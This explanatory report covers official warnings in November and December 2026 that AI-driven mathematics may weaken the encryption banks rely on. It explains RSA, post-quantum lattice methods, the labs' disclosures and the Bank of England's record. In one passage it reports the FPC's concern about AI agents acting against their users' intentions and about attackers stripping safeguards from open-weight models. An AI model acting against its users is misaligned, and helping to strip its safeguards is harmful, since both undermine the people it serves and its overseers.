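# Central bank warnings about AI and the encryption that protects banks, November and December 2026

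## Which encryption do banks use, and why could new mathematics weaken it?

Banks use encryption to keep accounts and payments private and to check that an instruction comes from the customer or bank named on it. In late November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, told financial firms to prioritize replacing their encryption. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, linked the danger to advances in AI mathematics. Two days later the Guardian reported that AI companies may hold undisclosed results in codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, that could matter to banks and governments within months.

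The warnings are mostly about public-key cryptography, which banks combine with an older kind, symmetric encryption. In symmetric encryption, both sides share one secret key. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is fast enough for large volumes of data. But both sides need the key before they can start, and a bank cannot deliver one in person to every customer. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each party two linked keys, one published and one kept private. Two parties who have never met can then agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. They can also check a digital signature, a code attached to a message that proves who sent it and that nobody has altered it since.

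*Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that public-key encryption and AES do different jobs and cannot replace each other. Public-key methods are slow, so systems use them to open a connection and prove identity, then switch to AES for the data itself.

### One payment, from login to settlement

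Before a banking app sends a customer's payment, it has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. That computer sends a certificate, a file containing the bank's name and public key. The file carries the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key is already installed on the customer's phone. The bank's computer also signs part of this exchange, which shows that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who could forge these signatures and divert the customer's traffic could run a copy of the bank's service that her phone would accept as genuine.

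The phone and the bank then carry out a key exchange. Each sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value, and both arrive at the same secret key. Someone who watched the whole exchange could not work out the key without solving a hard mathematical problem. If the key exchange were broken, an eavesdropper could work out the key from recorded traffic and read whatever followed, including the customer's password and the builder's account number.

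AES then encrypts the session with the key that the two sides have just agreed. The same layer detects tampering, so nobody can change £2,000 to £20,000 in transit without being noticed. If AES were broken, an eavesdropper could read the session without attacking the key exchange.

The customer approves the payment with her fingerprint. In many banking apps, this unlocks a private key on the phone, which signs the request. An attacker who could forge that signature could approve payments in her name, and the bank's records would show that she had agreed to them. The forged signature could then be used as evidence against her in a dispute. Cryptographers use the term non-repudiation to mean that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

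Her bank then instructs the builder's bank over a network that admits only approved institutions. Depending on the network, the message carries either a digital signature or a code that the sender computes with a shared secret key. The final step is settlement, which moves money from her bank's account at the central bank to the account of the builder's bank. Large payments generally settle one at a time and small ones in batches. In the UK, these accounts sit in the Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement service. An attacker who could forge a bank's signature could order transfers in its name, but would also need to get onto the closed network and past the limits and reconciliations that banks run. The sums are far larger than at the customer's end, and settlement is designed to be final.

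Signatures also protect the software on all of these machines. Auer and colleagues note that an attacker who forged a signature could pass off malicious code as an approved program.

### The RSA example

RSA is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who published it in 1977. It is one of the oldest public-key methods still in wide use, and an example with small numbers can show how it works.

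The owner of the keys picks two prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner then subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 60 × 52 = 3120. The owner picks a public exponent, here 17, that has no common factor with 3120 other than 1. The private exponent is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 17 and the result is divided by 3120. It is 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps everything else secret.

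To send the owner the number 65, a stranger raises it to the power 17, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeps the remainder after dividing by 3233, and gets back 65. Signing works the other way round. The owner raises 65 to the power 2753 and gets 588. Anyone can raise 588 to the public power 17, see 65 come out, and conclude that whoever produced 588 had the private exponent. (Real systems scramble and pad the message first, but the arithmetic is the same.)

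An attacker sees only 3233 and 17. If the attacker can find that 3233 is 61 × 53, they can repeat the owner's arithmetic: 60 × 52 gives 3120, and 3120 with 17 gives 2753. That number is all the attacker needs to read every message to the owner and sign anything in the owner's name.

Factoring 3233 takes a few minutes with a pencil. You can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reach the sixteenth prime, 53, which goes in exactly. A 2048-bit key, a common size today, uses a 617-digit number whose two prime factors have roughly 308 digits each. There are far more primes of that size than atoms in the observable universe, so trying them one by one is hopeless. The best published methods are much more efficient, but the work they require still climbs steeply with the length of the number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the factoring of an 896-bit challenge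 number in September 2026, which took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor for 30 years. By the standard formula for how the work grows, a 2048-bit number would need tens of billions of times as much. Nobody has publicly factored a properly generated key of that length.

### Why the difficulty could disappear

That formula describes the known methods and does not rule out a better one. No one has proved that factoring, or any other problem behind public-key cryptography, is hard. benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that we only suspect these problems are difficult, and that in principle someone could find an algorithm tomorrow that makes one of them easy. A proof that no fast method for factoring exists would also settle the P versus NP question, the central open problem of computer science. No one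 has shown that factoring is the only way to break RSA, either.

The reason to trust RSA is that able people have tried to break it for almost fifty years and failed. This is good evidence, but it covers only the attempts so far. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI could increase the scale of the effort. The main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred on any one subfield of the newer methods. It is also easy to check whether an attack has recovered the key, and AI developers know how to train models on problems whose answers are easy to check.

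The applied mathematician John D. Cook is more doubtful. AI systems have recently proved famous conjectures, but Cook (2026) observes in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that proving something mathematicians already believed does not break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, which he thinks takes more creativity. His argument does not rule out such an idea. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that, as of early December 2026, experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

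If a discovery made factoring a thousand times faster, longer keys would restore the margin of safety. But longer keys would not be enough against a method whose computing time grew only slowly with the length of the number, because no key short enough to use would be safe for long.

AES is in a better position than RSA because it has little structure for an attacker to exploit. Cook quotes the mathematician Ian Cassels, who called cryptography a "mixture of mathematics and muddle". RSA and related systems are nearly all mathematics. Their public and private keys need a clean structure to fit together, and an attacker can try to exploit that structure. AES has more muddle, because it puts the data through many rounds of substitution and mixing. Designers who are worried about its security can add rounds or lengthen the key.

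In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Minicrypt to a world in which only the second sort of method survives. AI Frontiers explains that symmetric encryption and even digital signatures would still work there, but strangers could no longer agree on a secret in public. People would have to receive their keys in advance, perhaps on a physical card. Banks would cope better than most businesses, since they already post their customers cards with secret keys in the chip. Secure connections would be much harder on the open web, where browsers connect to sites they have never contacted before.

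### The threat banks had planned for

Banks and their supervisors had been preparing for a different threat to public-key cryptography, the quantum computer, which exploits quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers efficiently. His method also solves the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, the other public-key family that banks rely on. In October 2025 a Bank of England paper warned that quantum computing could "render obsolete the asymmetric [public-key] cryptography algorithms underpinning the entire financial system", according to a summary in *Regulating for innovation*, by the law firm Freshfields. The quantum threat to AES is milder, and the usual defence is a 256-bit key.

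No existing quantum computer can break real keys this way. Auer and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of experts expected a machine that could within ten years and 50% within fifteen. Others, including the computer scientist Ben Recht, think the worry is overblown. In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), Recht writes that we are still using RSA 32 years after Shor's result, and that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer.

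A long timetable suits the quantum threat because somebody first has to build a large and expensive machine. Outsiders can follow at least some of the progress, although Auer and colleagues suspect that the first owner of a working machine might keep it secret. A new mathematical method for breaking the encryption, by contrast, could run in existing data centres, and passing on the ability would take only a copy of the method.

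New mathematics might also do narrower damage than Shor's method, which breaks both RSA and elliptic curves. A new way of factoring on ordinary computers could break RSA but leave elliptic curves secure. The difference would matter in the payment above, because the current version of TLS, the protocol that secures most connections between customers and banks, no longer uses RSA for key exchange, but many certificates still carry RSA signatures. A factoring breakthrough would therefore let attackers impersonate banks before it let them read old sessions.

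### What post-quantum methods rest on

The planned replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for candidates in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

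Both rest on problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. Anyone can do this by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in many hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described awkwardly. ML-KEM uses a version called "learning with errors", in which the task is to solve a long list of equations in the same unknowns, each with a small random error in its answer. School algebra would be enough to find the unknowns if the answers were exact, but each step magnifies the errors until the result is useless.

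The NIST designs keep keys small by using module lattices, grids with extra regularity, but that added structure could also help attackers. Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematics, and their hardness is also an assumption. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the theorem that ties ML-KEM to its underlying problem allows the real system to be weaker than the problem by a margin that the designers did not quantify. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some module lattices, but it requires far too many computing resources to be practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advised everyone to carry on with the switch.

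Other post-quantum candidates have failed outright. SIKE, which rested on a different kind of mathematics, got through NIST's early rounds, but in 2022 researchers broke it in about an hour on a standard PC. One NIST signature standard, SLH-DSA, avoids structured problems by relying on hash functions, which scramble data much as AES does. Its signatures are large and slow to produce. Key exchange has no equivalent, so designers must choose among structured problems.

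ML-KEM is already in everyday use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most web servers and browsers support it, including Chrome and Safari. Post-quantum signatures are much rarer.

### Stolen secrets and forged payments

Key exchange came first because of a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". An adversary copies encrypted traffic today and stores it until it can be decrypted. Adopting new encryption later does not protect the copies already taken. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

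This is the main concern for governments. A stolen informant's name or weapon design can do harm decades later, and the victim may never learn of the theft. Banks also hold some data that stays sensitive for a long time, such as identity documents and medical details in insurance files. But most payment records lose their value quickly. In 2036, a thief who read the record of a £2,000 transfer from 2026 would invade someone's privacy but gain little else.

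To forge a payment instruction, a criminal needs a working attack at the moment of the fraud, so nobody can collect a signature now and use it later to forge a past payment. Once banks notice forgeries, they can cancel the old keys. Until they do, the cautious course for a bank that cannot tell real instructions from false ones is to stop paying, but other banks are waiting for that money. Auer and colleagues make an exception for long-lived documents. A digitally signed mortgage may still be in force when forgery becomes possible, so lenders may need to sign such contracts again with a newer method.

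These differences explain why organisations usually replace key exchange before signatures. A US executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on the government's most important systems. This sequence makes sense if forgery is years away. It would make less sense after a sudden mathematical discovery, because forgery could begin as soon as someone had the method. For a bank, that may well be worse than the exposure of old records.

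The official bodies are similarly split between security and finance. The NSA handles signals intelligence and protects US government communications. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, advises businesses as well as the state. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors risks to the whole UK financial system, and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises individual banks and insurers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), chaired by Andrew Bailey, coordinates financial regulators internationally.

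## Who says that AI companies hold undisclosed advances in codebreaking?

The US government announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Before that, the public had heard mostly rumours. The best-known person passing them on was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work at OpenAI. Aaronson distinguished what people had told him from what he was guessing, but much of the coverage did not.

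### Suspicion in October

On 6 October OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. They saw that the same ability might be applied to the problems encryption depends on.

Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that none of the 376 papers on OpenAI's list dealt with cryptography, even though it is a branch of mathematics. He also repeated a claim that the big AI companies had begun discreetly checking whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. He linked to a post on Aaronson's blog for this claim, so his article is not independent support for what Aaronson wrote in November.

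The absence of cryptography from OpenAI's list is weak evidence. OpenAI could have left it out because its model had found something dangerous, or because it had found nothing worth publishing. Birch looked for signs that AI had made progress on the mathematics behind cryptography and found "some, but not yet where it matters most". His main example was already public. In July, Anthropic had reported a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew it.

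### What Aaronson knew

The claim that reached the newspapers comes from Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post of 25 November. The evening before, OpenAI and Anthropic had been uploading proofs that settled decades-old questions about computing. Several were lower bounds, which show that no method can do a job in fewer than a certain number of steps. Lower bounds don't threaten encryption, but Aaronson expected the same wave of research to produce new algorithms as well, and wrote that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems".

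That was a prediction, and he named no algorithm, system or date. He reasoned that AI had begun to make new discoveries possible across the whole subject, and that it would be strange if all of them were good news for cryptographers.

He was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in this area. He was much less sure what the bombshells were, and said he would remain so until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab. His information on that point was second-hand at best, and he worried that the exact results had been mangled in "a game of Telephone".

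Aaronson's sources may also have been less independent than "multiple" suggests. Many cryptographers had already received Anthropic's lattice paper in private briefings when he wrote, though it came out five days later. Several reliable people could each have told him about a bombshell and all have meant that paper.

By 27 November, Aaronson had firmer information. *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) imagines a phone call from a financial newsletter writer who wants to know which cryptocurrencies to dump. Amid the jokes, he says he has "specific information" that the labs will soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, and that it will not put any system now in use in imminent danger. He has also heard "endless rumors" of results that would be dangerous if they were real, but he has nothing specific about those.

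He gave two reasons for taking the worse rumours seriously anyway: many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be right, and it would take "astonishing good luck" for every current protocol to survive the new AI mathematicians intact. The first reason has some force, although people tend to remember the rumours that came true. The second concerns the odds over some unstated period, and it would be just as strong if no lab had found anything yet.

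The breakthrough he had vouched for became public on 30 November. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title, a short code computed from its text. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone who guesses the title can check the guess, so Hoskinson could later prove he had known the title when he posted the hash. Another user, Michael DeBono, then had AI models try plausible titles until one matched. Aaronson told the story that day in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), shortly before Anthropic published the paper.

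The paper presented the theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems, and it fitted his description of a large advance for specialists that posed no present danger to anyone's traffic. This suggests that his sources were good, but it lends little support to the worse rumours, because he had never vouched for them. On 30 November he still had "no specific information" about imminent dangers, only many rumours whose origin he could not trace.

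### How "months" entered the story

The Guardian ran its story on Saturday 28 November, and other outlets summarized it within hours. According to the Israeli site ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026), the Guardian reported that AI might have solved decades-old mathematical problems behind the encryption used by banks and government agencies. A leading mathematician suggested that everyone might be keeping quiet because the implications were so large. Another expert thought people should be ready for something to emerge suddenly.

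Neither remark, as ynet reported it, was a claim to have seen a result. The first is an inference from silence, and it has the same weakness as the October argument about the missing papers, since a lab would be quiet whether it had a terrible secret or nothing to report. The second is sensible advice whether or not anyone has found anything. ynet went further than either remark in its headline, which turned Aaronson's "bombshells" into a bomb that the labs were sitting on and that would cause worldwide chaos.

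The timescale of months may also come from Aaronson. *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to him the view that a discovery important to banks and governments could surface "in as soon as a few months". Aaronson gave no such timescale in his posts of 25 and 27 November, so if the words are his, he used them elsewhere, perhaps when speaking to the Guardian.

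The phrase is also vague, because a result could "surface" when a company publishes something it already holds, when a model finds something new, or when a criminal first uses it. Only the last would cost a bank money straight away, and it could come years after the others or never. Faisal called the claim a rumour in the body of the article and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed any such result, but the headline said that banks "may have months, not years".

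Another confusion concerned P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Axios ran a line above Basu and Sabin (2026), *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warning that if AI settles this question, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk. The risk depends on the answer. A proof that P equals NP would break public-key cryptography if it came with a method fast enough to use, but Aaronson expects AI to prove the opposite. He noted in *Every call* that proving P does not equal NP would for the first time open up the possibility of proving modern cryptography secure. It would not be enough by itself, since factoring could be easy even if some other problems are hard.

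Some specialists urged caution. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) wrote on 30 November that he had no inside knowledge, and he distinguished results that cryptographers would publish from results that break live traffic. Even a major result of the first kind may do no practical harm, because the people who design encryption expect attacks to improve and leave a safety margin. A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had formed to assess results found by AI, and Schneier guessed from its list of members that they were expecting news about public-key methods more than about symmetric ones like AES. His inference is reasonable, but the list was his only evidence.

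Owners of cryptocurrency had their own reason to follow all this, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who could forge them could spend other people's coins, and no bank could reverse the payment. Aaronson's comic caller was one of many people who wanted trading tips, and Aaronson told readers whose main worry was their Bitcoin wallet to look for rumours elsewhere. According to Aaronson, one of the people who called for his university to fire him also had money at stake, as an investor in the quantum-computer maker D-Wave. That critic had insisted that only a quantum computer could threaten encryption.

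### What officials and companies confirmed

The claim was only a rumour until 2 December, when the NSA announced that "frontier SI companies" had come to the US government to "responsibly disclose" discoveries that weaken some of the encryption people now use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. The same day the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

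This is much better evidence than anything available in November. The NSA employs many cryptographers, had heard from the companies directly and made the claim under its own name. But it did not identify the companies, the affected systems or the kind of weakness, or say how much computing an attack would need. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him.

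Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government in their own statement and strongly supported moving to post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Signing it does not mean that each company holds a secret result. Cloudflare, for example, is a web infrastructure company with good reasons to want its customers to upgrade whatever the AI labs have found.

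Only press reports identify the companies that made the discoveries. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cites the Financial Times and The Information for the claim that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, and that these findings were separate from the lattice research Anthropic had released. The item in The Information appears to relay someone else's report, so the two citations may have the same source. Zvi, who writes a widely read AI blog, added that as far as he understood, nobody had "cracked" encryption, and that much of the early talk looked like a misreading of Aaronson.

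An undisclosed advance against RSA or another older method would explain the urgency of the warnings much better than the published lattice paper does. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presents the NSA's advice as following Anthropic's disclosure, and the dates fit, with the paper on Monday and the advice on Wednesday. But the NSA wants operators to move faster to its approved suite of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, which centres on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards whose mathematics the Anthropic paper weakened. Although the paper is no reason to stay with RSA, which a quantum computer would break more easily, it gives operators no new reason to leave RSA sooner.

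This is an inference from the wording. The NSA could have had several discoveries in mind, including some that affect only minor or outdated systems. It could also have used the news to push for a change it already wanted. The advisory came out 30 days before all new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, so a reminder was likely in December anyway.

### Do the two US statements conflict?

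In the joint statement, the three agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In its own release, the NSA spoke of "a significant threat" and told operators to speed up "immediately". The NSA signed both texts, which appeared within a day of each other, though a reader who saw both headlines could easily conclude that the government was contradicting itself.

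The two statements can be reconciled, because the joint statement concerned only the discoveries, while the NSA applied "significant threat" to the discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers together. The NSA was also writing for different readers, the people who run or supply national security systems. Those systems hold classified information or support military operations, so an enemy will spend far more on reading them than on reading ordinary business records.

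"Immediately" also refers to when work should begin, not to when an attack will arrive. Replacing encryption takes years. The NSA was especially worried about hardware that checks signatures on its own basic software, because the owner may be unable to update the algorithm after buying the device. Someone ordering such equipment in December 2026 is choosing the cryptography it will use for its whole life, so that buyer's decision is urgent even if the danger is ten years away.

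Some of the NSA's instructions are less alarming than they sound. Its guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, and Matishak and Martin note that some of these are widely used on websites. A bank may well use some of them too. But the government approves only a short list of methods for its most sensitive systems, and a method can be missing from that list without being weak.

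Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, wanted organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to move faster. He recommended that most users take "a measured approach" and improve their security in general.

In their joint statement, the agencies denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread. It could still be immediate but confined to a few systems, or cover most of the internet but lie some years away. In the first case, a bank would check whether it owns any of the affected systems and switch them off. In the second, it would start a long programme of replacement. The two statements are consistent with each other, but a bank cannot work out a deadline from them.

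### Should the details stay secret?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first, wait for a fix and then publish. The NSA's phrase "responsibly disclose" refers to this custom. Researchers wait because criminals can use a published attack at once, while defenders need time to respond. The danger would be greater with a new mathematical method because it is easy to copy.

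There is a serious argument for saying as little as the US government did, because even a hint can help an attacker. DeBono recovered the title of Anthropic's paper from a code that was supposed to reveal nothing, because a computer could produce enough sensible guesses. A rival lab that learned which algorithm was vulnerable could set its own models to work on it, knowing that they were likely to find the weakness.

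But the custom of waiting for a repair works best when the repair is quick. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks. The US government's 2030 deadline for key exchange is still years away, and many private organisations will take longer. An advance in codebreaking would have to stay secret for years, while a growing number of people knew about it. If the press reports are right, two companies made such advances at about the same time, which suggests that others could too. Secrecy would then mainly keep the news from defenders, since a hostile government that found the method itself would be unlikely to announce it.

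Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the danger have said almost nothing. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep quiet, and if they talk they risk losing access to the most important event in their field during their careers. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one statement late on 3 December. NIST named no algorithms in it and did not link to it from its home page.

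That left the NSA as the most useful public source of technical information, which Soghoian finds uncomfortable because many cryptographers regard the agency as hostile. Its job is to read other people's communications, and in 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in it. The advice of December 2026 may be sound, but people who remember that episode will want to check it and have not been given the information to do so.

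Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the advice surprised him, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new and cryptographers have studied them far less than the methods they replace. Switching is clearly worthwhile if RSA has a newly discovered flaw, but less clearly so if the flaw lies elsewhere. Outsiders cannot compare the risks of the old and new methods while the government keeps the flaw secret.

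Without this detail, a bank doesn't know what to replace first. It should start with its certificates if the weakness is in RSA signatures, or with its key exchange if the weakness is in the elliptic-curve method used there. Until it knows, it has to prepare for both and may spend its first year on the wrong one.

Silence also causes confusion. Geller found experts telling businesses to stay calm and adopt the new algorithms quickly, which is good advice but hard to summarize in a headline. Nearly a week later, the summary line on Newkey-Burden (2026), *The AI encryption scare*, read "AI code-breaking protocols are weaker than previously thought". In fact, codebreaking has become stronger, and the encryption may be weaker than previously thought.

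Aaronson's own complaint is narrower and harder to answer. He did not understand why Anthropic had not released the lattice paper as soon as the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. For several days, people who knew the paper existed could not see that it was fairly harmless, and were free to imagine the worst. Prompt publication would have posed little security risk and would have separated the real result from the speculation.

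Some critics think the debate should begin before disclosure, with why the companies were looking for these weaknesses in the first place. Graham Lovelace, who writes about AI and the media, asks this question and objects that the US authorities praised the companies when they should have been asking it too. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* does open with a tribute to American technology. Lovelace also says that the companies have "cracked" the formulae behind cryptography, which nobody has shown. A good answer to his question is that cryptographers trust a method only after capable people have tried to break it, and a flaw that a friendly lab reports is better than one that an enemy keeps secret. His point about cost is stronger, because the companies chose when to run these searches, and banks, governments and everyone else must now pay to replace their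 systems on a schedule they did not set.

There are options between full publication and silence. The government could name the affected systems but keep the method secret. Banks would then know what to replace first. Attackers would also learn where to look, but they can already guess that RSA and elliptic curves are the most likely targets. CIRG could examine results in private and tell the public how serious they are, which would give people a judgement from someone other than the NSA or the companies. A company could also show that it can break RSA without explaining how, by publishing the factors of a large challenge number that nobody else has factored. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors together.

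## What did the Bank of England say about AI and encryption?

The Bank of England published its warning about encryption on Thursday 26 November 2026, two days before the Guardian story and six days before the US government's announcement. The Bank told financial firms to prioritise replacing older encryption methods, mainly because of quantum computers. In the Record of its meeting, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) mentioned AI as a threat to encryption in a single clause. It did not suggest that an attack was months away or name any discovery. By 2 December the Bank's tone was more urgent.

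### Bailey's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey had already warned about AI in the summer, but that warning was about cyberattacks. As chair of the Financial Stability Board, he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August. Reuters reported that Bailey called the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. He also said that many countries had no system to manage the deployment of advanced models.

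The letter is dated 28 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. In it, Bailey wrote that frontier AI (the most capable models) might be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk".

One of his main worries was that banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so an attacker who got into one supplier could reach many banks at once. He therefore asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial*. SC Media UK's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure* describes two practical consequences. Banks will have to install fixes faster because AI models find software flaws quickly, though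 someone still has to write and test each fix. Banks should also be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

None of these accounts mentions codebreaking. The Financial Stability Board (2026) announced the letter in a press release that discusses cyber risk but never mentions cryptography. The same is true of the summary published with the letter itself, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

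The two problems need different repairs. Most cyberattacks use a mistake in a particular program, which its maker can correct. If someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers, RSA will be insecure even in programs that contain no mistakes, and every organisation that relies on it will become vulnerable at the same time. Some of Bailey's advice would still help, since firms that have planned for many failures at once are better prepared for any cause. Rebuilding from bare metal would help much less, because a bank that wiped its machines and reinstalled everything would check the new software with signatures that an attacker could forge.

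The FPC next met on 25 September. Five days later, Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that Bailey wanted rigorous testing of frontier models. The dangers in Ingham's summary are cyber threats and $450 billion of AI-related debt. The committee had, however, considered encryption before November. In its November Record, it referred to earlier advice that firms "should begin planning now", without giving its date.

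### The FPC's account of the risk

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) gives the committee's reasoning on encryption. It covers the meeting of 19 November and came out on the same day as the November edition of the Bank's twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

Bailey chaired the meeting. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, and Katharine Braddick, the chief executive of the PRA, also attended. The FPC discussed technology jointly with two other Bank committees, one for supervising banks and insurers and one for payment systems and clearing houses. The Bank does not attribute the views in this discussion to individual members, and the FPC tries to reach decisions by consensus. The wording on encryption is therefore as much Breeden's and Braddick's as Bailey's. Breeden also presented the Report in a video on the Bank's website.

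The committee's main statement was "Further ahead, quantum computing could compromise widely used cryptography and hence cyber security". It called an orderly move to quantum-resistant methods a priority and said this affected decisions firms had to take now.

According to *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求 并警示AI热潮背后的债务风险* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), this was the first time the Bank had used the Financial Stability Report to ask firms to prioritize new encryption. That is compatible with the FPC's reference to earlier advice, because the committee had previously told firms to start planning and now ranked the work among their priorities. The committee expressed this as a judgement, and encryption is not on the list of outstanding formal Recommendations and Directions at the end of the Record.

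Only three of the 65 numbered paragraphs in the meeting's published account concern quantum computing and encryption, while 26 concern bank capital. Cailian Press mentioned encryption in the body of its story but not in the headline, which covered the cut in capital requirements and the debt behind the AI boom.

Those three paragraphs are more specific than the summary. The committee was worried about public-key cryptography and noted that data secure today may not stay secure. But on financial stability, it wrote more about trust in "financial contracts, transactions and long-lived authoritative records" than about stolen secrets.

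One example of such a record is the register of who owns a company's shares. Suppose a computer accepts changes to the register only if they carry a valid digital signature. If anyone can forge the signature, an owner can no longer rely on the register to prove that she owns her shares, and a lender must be more cautious about accepting them as security for a loan. Even if nobody has tampered with her entry, it becomes doubtful once people know that forgery is possible.

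The FPC thought the consequences would be worst if the failure reached systemically important firms, financial market infrastructures such as clearing houses, or suppliers that many firms share. A bank can usually protect itself against the loss of one supplier by keeping a second, but this helps less if both rely on the same public-key method. For severe disruption of any kind, the committee recommended that firms be able to restore critical data from immutable back-ups, which are copies that nobody can change after they are made. These would help more here. With a copy from before the forgeries began, a registrar could settle a dispute about who owned the shares without relying on signatures.

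### AI in one clause

The FPC discussed AI at length under a separate heading. It was concerned about AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can remove the safeguards from these models and use them to find software flaws faster. Encryption does not appear in that part of the Bank of England Record.

The committee connected AI to encryption a page later, under the heading for quantum computing, where it wrote that public-key methods could fail because of quantum computers or through "the use of frontier AI to exploit cryptographic vulnerabilities". The Bank gave much more weight to quantum computing, which has the heading, the sentence in the summary and the proposed remedy. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed the mention of AI. The encryption passage in Cailian Press, for instance, mentions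 only quantum computing.

Those nine words are also ambiguous because a "cryptographic vulnerability" could be either a mistake in the program that carries out the encryption or a weakness in the mathematics itself, such as a faster way to factor large numbers. The best-known example of the first kind is Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, which let attackers read private keys from a server's memory. The mathematics was sound, and operators fixed the problem by updating the software and then replacing their keys. AI models are already good at finding such bugs.

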